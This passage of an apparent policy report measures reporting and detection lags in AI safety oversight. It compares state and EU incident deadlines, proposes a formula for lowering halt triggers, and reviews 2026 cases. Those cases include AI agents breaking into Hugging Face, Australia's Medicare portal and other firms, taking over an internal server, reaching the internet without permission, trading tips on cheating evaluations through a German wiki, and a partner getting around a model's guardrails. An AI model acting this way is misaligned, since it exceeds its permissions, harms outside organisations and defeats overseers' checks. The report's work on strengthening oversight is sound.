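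This objection is weak against the laws as they stand, because most kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or damage on a huge scale, and such events should be rare. It would matter much more if legislators also required reports of threshold crossings, thefts without injury or raw test results. Reports could take longer to reach the federal government, since all three laws let state officials decide whether to share them.

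Triage, or sorting reports so that staff deal with the most urgent first, would reduce the harm a backlog causes. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 10 November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists triage among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. It recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to sort the incident reports.

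The current reporting form would make triage difficult. SB 53 requires the form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. From these, an official might not be able to tell whether the model was still running, whether copies existed outside the company or whether the behaviour had happened before. A developer should be able to say what it knows about each of these questions within 72 hours, even if it needs weeks to find the cause. Adding them to the form would make early reports more useful and would answer much of the objection about quality.

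Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these reporting rules work. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's SB 53 does not require its summaries to state how long after an incident each report arrived. Including this would be easy and would give the first regular measurements of the reporting lag.

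### The deadlines compared

The state penalties in this table apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | Trigger | Start of the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 52 | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Model meets the condition, or developer learns that it will | 2 weeks | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
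| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident | For Code signatories, the day the company learns that its model was involved | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for Code signatories | AI Office | Same as Article 52 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
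| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| All three states, urgent cases | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As for the state's other incident reports |
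| All three states, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Fixed schedule | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | The state's emergency agency, or New York's new office | As for the state's incident reports |

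## How long the lags have been, case by case

In 2026, AI agents from four companies broke into systems outside their developers' control, and dates made public since then allow rough measurements of each lag. An incident shows that a model had the capability by that day, but not when it crossed a threshold, so measuring from an incident gives only a minimum for the detection lag.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

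OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest dates. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in their own network. They linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, and OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

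The authorities heard about the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For about four days, officials could have known that some AI agent was capable of such an attack but not whose it was, so no regulator could have halted the model.

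OpenAI also had evidence of a problem for longer than those nine days. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared software server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The recognition lag was 15 days counted from 5 July and about 55 counted from 26 May.

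According to OpenAI's report, its agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server software on 26 June, and OpenAI reported a flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. The agents had therefore crossed any capability threshold set at finding and exploiting unknown flaws at least 15 days before the intrusion. OpenAI had started training the model that drove most of the attack only on 11 June, according to Willison. The 30 days from then to the intrusion could have fallen between two rounds of quarterly testing.

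The case also shows how long a voluntary halt can take. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, five days after making the link to Hugging Face, and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family on 29 July. A developer acting on a regulator's order might well need as long. Automatic shutdown should be quicker, but in a separate incident on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

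### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The government's side is best documented in the Medicare case, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence in Australian time. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The team found it while reviewing past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

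OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach (84 counting from the American date). OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it is better to report with partial information.

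The government then needed time of its own.

| Date | Step | Days since OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 1 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence and cyber security agency) and takes the portal offline | 5 |
| 16 September | The directorate contacts OpenAI | 6 |
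| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 9 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 13 |

Five days is reasonably quick for confirming a software flaw, but the flaw was the less important part of the news. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. When the minister's office asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief replied that it had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. The institute therefore heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. A regulator that wants to know about capabilities has to ensure such reports reach people who will read them as evidence of capabilities.

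Questions from elected politicians did not bring the Medicare breach to light any sooner. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August about the incidents disclosed in July, and called its 31 August reply insufficient. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Casar's colleague Pat Ryan, the two had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases and the company had refused to answer. By 31 August, the breach had been in OpenAI's records for at least 19 days.

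### Anthropic, Google and the German wiki

Fewer dates are available for the remaining incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates those evaluations back to April. If the first breach happened that month, it became public 91 to 120 days later. Anthropic's staff found the breaches when they reviewed old evaluation runs, so most of that time was probably recognition lag, when the evidence was in the logs but nobody had noticed it.

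Google's lag was longer, at 110 to 140 days. Its Gemini model hacked into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, and Google disclosed this on 18 September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. Google may have known for most of that time or very little of it, so the delay could be mainly reporting lag or mainly recognition lag. KTVU also lists a breach by Meta's Muse model under 5 August but gives no separate date for the attack.

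OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity.

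In the wiki case, the European Commission, a regulator with legal powers, told journalists on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but it would not say when the report had arrived. The Commission can work out the reporting lag if OpenAI told it when the company discovered the activity. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline in the EU's Code of Practice, because they don't have these dates.

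### When governments learned about Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a better test of the detection lag than the incidents, because the news was about what the model could do. METR evaluated an early version in March 2026 and added the result, a time horizon of at least 16 hours, to its public tracker on 8 May, 38 to 68 days later. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in April. That month, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a select group of companies, so that they could strengthen their defences first. It considered the model's hacking ability too powerful for a broad release, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

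At least one government therefore had its own evidence within about 60 days of METR's evaluation, and possibly within a few days. Anthropic must have known by the April announcement, and probably knew earlier, since its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development. None of these dates establishes when the crossing happened. METR could give only a lower bound, and the British institute's tests ended while the model's performance was still rising, so both bodies learned that the model was very capable but not how capable.

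This fairly quick result depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In September the company said it had decided not to submit a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the British institute before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. Submission was voluntary, so although the government had learned about one model within weeks, it had no assurance of learning about the next.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

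The fastest government action among these cases followed a tip from another company. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had guardrails that blocked certain requests about hacking and biology. A partner that CNN identified as Amazon found a way around them, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), and the government heard about it. Officials called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026).

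On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic disabled both. If Amazon found the weakness after launch, only days passed between the discovery and the order, including the time taken by the report and the officials' first assessment.

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order | 0 |
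| 15 June | Anthropic's staff meet officials in Washington | 3 |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for selected American organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring access | 19 |

These dates show how fast a government can decide, but little about how fast it can detect a dangerous capability. Anthropic already knew that the underlying model was good at hacking and had built the guardrails for that reason. Officials learned that the guardrails had a hole, and Anthropic disputed how much the hole mattered. Mowshowitz writes that the method amounted to asking the model to fix a piece of code, and that older public models easily found the same weaknesses in the demonstration. He also argues that nobody can close such a hole without making the model worse at writing secure code. If he is right, the order rested on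 weak evidence. Acting before officials had studied the method could still be defensible, because a hacker could have used it in the meantime.

The government did much of its assessment after the order. In his letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models before lifting the controls. He also cited Anthropic's pledge to address security risks and its agreement to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Neither side described the technical changes. In effect this was a provisional halt, imposed on early evidence before the government had worked out whether it was needed. It kept Anthropic's best public model off the market for nearly three weeks. The order restricted who could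 use the two models and did not mention training.

### The lags side by side

The table counts each lag from the first dated event. If the date a government found out is not public, the table uses the day the public found out, which is the latest the government could have known.

| Case | Start of the count | Testing and recognition lags | Reporting lag | Assessment lag | Decision lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
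| Hugging Face | Intrusion begins, 11 July | 9 days | At most 1 day | Not public | No known order to halt |
| Medicare portal | Breach, 19 June | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 5 days to confirm the flaw, 9 to reach the AI Safety Institute | No known order to halt |
| Anthropic's tests | First breach, April | 91 to 120 days, including reporting | Not separable | Not public | No known order to halt |
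| Google's tests | Breaches, May | 110 to 140 days, including reporting | Not separable | Not public | No known order to halt |
| German wiki | Agents' posts, by June | Not public | Not public; Commission had a report by 7 September | Not public | No known order to halt |
| Mythos Preview | METR's evaluation, March | Not public | At most about 60 days, to the British tests | Not public | No known order to halt |
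| Fable 5 | System card, 9 June | Not applicable; a partner found the weakness | Within 3 days, if found after launch | Mostly after the order, up to 18 days | Within 3 days, if found after launch |

We have a reasonably clear date for when the developer recognised the problem only in the Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases, and both dates come from OpenAI. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the link, but took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government.

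### What a 72-hour or 15-day limit would have changed

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The table shows when reports on OpenAI's two cases would have been due if a 72-hour or 15-day limit had applied, counting from each date when the company held relevant evidence.

| Start of the clock | What OpenAI had found | Due under a 72-hour limit | Due under a 15-day limit |
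|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate) | Agents reaching the internet without permission | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity from a hacking evaluation | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents in control of an internal server | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |
| 12 August | Medicare breach | 15 August | 27 August |

In the Hugging Face case, when the clock starts matters more than whether the limit is 72 hours or 15 days. If it started with the link on 20 July, OpenAI's public announcement the next day would have come before either deadline, but nine days of the ten-day lag would already have passed. If it started on 5 July, a 72-hour report would have arrived three days before the intrusion, and a 15-day report a week after it ended. The earlier report would have helped only if the regulator had understood it and acted within those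 three days, and Services Australia took longer than that to confirm a flaw.

The Medicare email missed the 72-hour deadline by 26 days and the 15-day deadline by 14. Meeting the first would have cut the lag from 83 days to 57, and meeting the second, to 69. Neither would have shortened the period of up to 54 days, about two-thirds of the total, before OpenAI knew of the breach. They probably would not have shortened most of the delay in Anthropic's case either.

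A duty to look for incidents would target this earlier part of the lag. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to amend its law to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could breach a third party's security. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which would have brought recognition forward by at least ten days. The company already knew the details of that attack when it made the estimate, so it may be too hopeful about the next one. Searching old logs is slower and expensive. Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated chips.

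### Why the real lags are probably longer

The record contains only cases that somebody found. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The table omits lags that have not ended, and long lags are more likely to be among them, so the table probably understates the typical lag. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so it leaves out older incidents. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations, and Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving their agents. Seven cases are a small and unrepresentative sample of those incidents.

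The cases also show what models did, which depends on opportunity as well as ability. An agent that could break into a network may not do so until a task gives it a reason to and it finds a way out of its confinement. Months could therefore pass between a model gaining a dangerous capability and the first incident, and every count that starts with an intrusion omits that time. A model that can guide a novice towards a biological weapon might cause no incident until somebody misuses it.

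Most of the dates come from the companies. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window excluded the signals of May and June and the alert of 19 July, whose dates determine the recognition lag. Nolan adds that the investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. Dates can also change as an investigation continues. Hugging Face later corrected the duration of the attack in its own published account, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

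## Setting the trigger low enough to cover the lag

A halt rule can allow for the lag by setting its trigger below the dangerous capability threshold. If it takes six months to discover that a model has passed the trigger and to stop its training, the trigger must be a level the model passes at least six months before it would reach the threshold. The trigger has to be lower if models improve faster.

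### The formula

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every d months, and L months pass between a model passing the trigger and an order taking effect. L is the sum of the testing, recognition, reporting and decision lags, counted from the trigger instead of the threshold. In that time the capability doubles L/d times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). The order takes effect just as the model reaches the threshold if:

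trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(L/d)

If the lag equals the doubling time, the trigger has to be half as high as it would be with no lag, and if the lag is twice the doubling time, a quarter as high. With a four-month doubling time, each extra month of lag lowers the trigger by about 16%, no matter which step causes the delay.

The formula only works for a measure that grows by a steady percentage, and the time horizon is the best candidate. According to METR's tracker, an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or hyperbolic curve.

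### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. The threshold is a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and the lag is six months:

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Longest wait for the next round of tests | 3 |
| Running and analysing the tests | 1 |
| Reporting to the regulator | 0.5 |
| Deciding and issuing the order | 1.5 |

One month for testing is a fair allowance. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the software often breaks, and reviewers then have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 (METR 2026). Half a month for reporting matches the deadlines in European law (two weeks) and Californian law (15 days). The time needed for a decision is the least certain, because the American government restricted Claude Fable 5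 within days but took weeks to assess whether the restriction had been right.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger for a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 14 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | just under 10 hours |

The calculation deliberately uses the longest wait between tests. Using the average wait of a month and a half would shorten the lag to 4.5 months and raise the trigger to 18 hours at a four-month doubling time. But if models pass the trigger at random times between rounds, about half of them would reach the threshold before the order took effect with that higher trigger.

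METR's warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable affects the threshold more than the trigger. Evaluators using the task suite behind that warning couldn't tell a 40-hour model from a 25-hour one with any confidence, but readings of 10 or 14 hours are within its range. The margin therefore brings the rule down to a level that evaluators can measure, except with a seven-month doubling time, which puts the trigger at 22 hours.

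### Where the doubling times come from

The seven-month figure comes from the March 2025 METR paper by Kwa and colleagues that introduced the time horizon. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, tested models on the same tasks, and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged task suite. The doubling time for the whole series stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure ran from 107 to 161 days, which would put the trigger in the example between 12 and 18 hours. The 89-day figure, for which METR gave no interval, puts it just under 10 hours. On the old suite, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days, so the choice of tasks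 can raise the trigger to 12.5 hours.

The four-month figure that Newsroom America reported in November is a reasonable central value, since it lies between METR's two faster estimates and is close to the 4.7 months that AISI found for hacking. A rule-maker who is unsure should still lean towards the faster figures, because losing time to an early halt is better than allowing the crossing with a late one.

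The doubling time is probably more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would move the 14-hour trigger only to between about 12.5 and 15.5 hours. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error cancels out if the threshold and the trigger come from the same flawed scale. It matters if officials choose 40 hours because they believe that a real week's work is dangerous, and then use a benchmark to check whether a model can do it.

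METR's March analysis of its methods found that noise in the task lengths may make the 50% horizons of the best models look too high, whereas regulators worry most about estimates that are too low. Correcting for the noise would cut the horizons by roughly 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A model with a true horizon of 10 hours might therefore be measured at 14 hours and cause a false alarm.

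Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is not equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relation was close to the one METR assumes, which is mildly reassuring for triggers between 10 and 40 hours. The reanalysis also suggests that the trend since 2024 may overstate the current pace, because some of the models in it were moving through the easier range.

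These figures have two limits. First, they describe the best public models at release, whose time horizons rise in steps. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5.3 hours and Opus 4.6 at about 12, a step that would use up most of a 2.8-fold margin. Second, they mainly describe software work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, so a 2.8-fold margin might carry over to other dangers, but a 14-hour trigger would not.

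### What lowers the trigger further

The example assumes that the first round of tests after a model passes the trigger detects that it has passed. If that round misses this and the next one catches it, the lag grows from six months to nine, the margin grows from 2.8 to 4.8, and the trigger falls to 8.4 hours. Bova and colleagues' model of weak tests suggests that such misses could be common.

Post-release gains need a separate allowance, because the doubling time compares new models with old ones and leaves out later improvements to the same model. If better scaffolds and prompts could multiply a model's horizon by g after its last test, the formula becomes:

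trigger = threshold ÷ (g × 2^(L/d))

Nobody has a reliable general value for g, and earlier compute-equivalent estimates don't convert directly into hours. If g is 2, the 14-hour trigger falls to 7 hours. An order to stop training ends the growth that L covers, but users can keep improving the scaffold around a model for as long as it is in use, so the allowance for g has no natural end date.

An accelerating trend has a larger effect because it changes the exponent. The table applies METR's estimate for Anthropic to a four-month doubling time. That estimate is about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The table keeps the six-month lag and leaves out post-release gains.

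| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 2.8 | 14 hours |
| 1.3 times | 3.1 months | 3.9 | 10 hours |
| 2 times | 2 months | 8 | 5 hours |
| 3 times | 1.3 months | 23 | under 2 hours |

This calculation probably overstates the effect, because the four-month figure may already include some of the acceleration. Converting METR's benchmark index to time horizons also relies on a rule of thumb, which Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR attributed most of it to AI. A regulator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the margin depends only on the pace.

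A regulator needs to update the pace. Mowshowitz writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. Six weeks later, METR estimated about 2. If METR's estimate is right, a law that fixed the doubling time at its 2025 value would now set the trigger several times too high. It would be better for the law to fix the formula and for the regulator to recalculate the trigger after each round, using data that include unreleased models.

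### Buffers in company frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a numerical margin of this kind. It required tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, set to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. The sixfold buffer covered the fourfold interval and left a factor of 1.5 for everything else. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that factor would last about two months, but testing, reporting and deciding take three months in the worked example. The buffer was slightly too small by that standard, though anyone could check it.

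The 2024 version of the policy replaced the fixed multiple with informal forecasts of whether further training and better elicitation would take a model past the threshold before the next full round of tests. Unlike a fixed multiple, a forecast can account for changes in pace, but it is much harder for an outsider to dispute.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds. Its 2024 framework described "early warning" tests, with a pass mark meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level of capability, which the company calls a critical capability level, before the next tests. This allows for the interval between tests but not the time needed to report and decide. In the worked example, a buffer for only the three-month interval would put the trigger at about 24 hours instead of 14.

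In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one of the company's hacking capability levels without reaching the level itself, and that later versions might reach it within months. The company planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. This kind of alert starts preparations but does not require a halt. Still, the case shows that a developer can run a test with a deliberate margin and publish the result.

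The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, poor elicitation and safeguards that fail. These are the right things to count, but the Code gives no formula or minimum size. Stelling and colleagues also argue that thresholds should include margins, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and found thresholds that relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". A company can't divide a threshold by 2.8 if the threshold is defined only by such words, so it has to state the threshold as a number, or at least as a named set of tasks, before its margin means anything.

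### Inspection intervals for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, faces a similar timing problem. A state could secretly divert plutonium or uranium from a power programme, and inspectors want to find out before it has a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines the "conversion time" of each kind of material as the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming the facilities and other components are ready. The IAEA roughly bases its goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion on those times.

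| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA thus inspects most often where a state could finish soonest. The margin formula gives the same kind of schedule if it starts from the trigger and works out the testing interval:

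longest interval = d × log₂(threshold ÷ trigger) − time for testing, reporting and deciding

With a four-month doubling time, a model takes four months to go from a 20-hour trigger to 40 hours. Testing, reporting and deciding take three of those months, so testing rounds must be no more than one month apart. With a 28-hour trigger, the model reaches 40 hours in only two months, so no testing schedule is frequent enough unless testing, reporting and deciding get faster.

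The comparison fails in several places. A model in training becomes more dangerous between inspections, and may do so faster each year, while stored plutonium does not. The doubling time is estimated from a curve fitted to a few dozen past models, whereas conversion times come from well-understood chemistry and metalworking. Inspectors can weigh and seal material, and they know that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is the amount to worry about. An evaluation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, and experts disagree about how much ability is dangerous. A developer can also cross a threshold by accident during an ordinary run, whereas diverting material takes a deliberate decision.

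The nuclear inspection schedule is a compromise. The detection goal for plutonium metal is one month, although a state could convert it in 7 to 10 days, so a diversion could succeed before inspectors are due to detect it. More frequent inspections cost more and disrupt the plants. AI developers would resist frequent testing for the same reasons, but a regulator can make up for infrequent tests by lowering the trigger, whereas the IAEA cannot lengthen the conversion time of plutonium.

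### Triggers below the models already in use

The obvious objection to a margin large enough to cover the lag is that it would already have stopped the industry. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so by March 2026 models had passed the two lower triggers in the worked example. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd is right, models would already be close to a 40-hour threshold when the rule took effect.

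Once a model passes the trigger, training could reach the threshold before anyone manages to stop it. This is little evidence that the models people already use are dangerous, so a regulator could halt the training of more capable successors and leave a 16-hour model on sale, provided the allowance for post-release gains is large enough. The halt would still be very costly for developers.

Officials could instead raise the threshold, which is right if 40 hours was too low. The choice of 40 hours ought to be based on what a 40-hour model can do in a particular field. But if a regulator raises the threshold whenever models approach it, the rule never takes effect. Stelling and colleagues describe a related danger in company frameworks, several of which measure risk relative to competitors, so companies' standards could weaken together.

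A better response is to shorten the lag. The following figures keep the 40-hour threshold and the four-month doubling time.

| Change to the six-month lag | New lag | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 14 hours |
| Monthly tests instead of quarterly | 4 months | 20 hours |
| Developer must stop as soon as it has the result | 4 months | 20 hours |
| Both | 2 months | 28 hours |

The tighter schedule need not apply all the time. A 14-hour reading could serve only as an alert, after which the developer must test monthly and stop training at once if a result reaches 28 hours. With quarterly rounds that each take a month, the alert arrives at most four months after the model passes 14 hours, by which time it is at about 28. If the developer starts another round that day, the result comes a month later and training stops at about 34 hours, below the 40-hour threshold. This two-stage rule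 lets training continue for up to five months after the model passes 14 hours. It still fails if the model improves in a sudden jump, or if either round misses the capability.

Even this version may come too late for the strongest models if Todd's estimate is correct, but Naam rejects that estimate as a guide to real work. He calculates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On that evidence, the 50% horizon for real research at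 OpenAI is below four hours, well short of a 14-hour trigger.

Naam makes a good case for setting the threshold and the trigger on real tasks if the danger is AI taking over AI research. The doubling time would then also have to come from real tasks, and he finds that it is much longer than the benchmark trend implies, so the margin would shrink too. But only the developers hold the data, and they estimate both how long the tasks are and whether the agents succeeded. The argument is weaker for hacking. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has improved models most where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a break-in. Benchmark horizons are therefore a closer guide to hacking than to research, and a hacking trigger that models in use have already passed is harder to dismiss as a measurement error.

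## Acting on "cannot rule out" instead of proof

Even when the trigger is set below the threshold, as the margin formula requires, somebody still has to prove that a model has passed the trigger. A developer can also allow for the lag by changing the standard of evidence and treating a model as over the threshold until tests show that it is under. Precautions then start at the first serious doubt, before the checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this since 2025, mostly to add safeguards and only once to pause work on a model.

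### Precautionary classifications, 2025 to early 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025 required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, adopt the next level of safeguards, and check that the model did not need an even higher level.

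Anthropic applied the rule that month to Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model could do this. But Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for stricter protection. It released the model with filters that block weapons-related answers and limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems, which make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic also wanted to start early so it could refine these measures before it needed them. It said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

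OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as "High" in biology, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but says the company had no definitive evidence that it could. Earlier models had already been close to that level. Each recent gain looked minor alone, but OpenAI believed that several together could bring a model to that level. It gave GPT-5 the same classification in August, again without definitive evidence.

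OpenAI used a more formal method for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "canary thresholds", which are pass marks on three hacking tests: contest problems, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the "High" level in hacking, so it can rule out that level only for a model that fails at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High.

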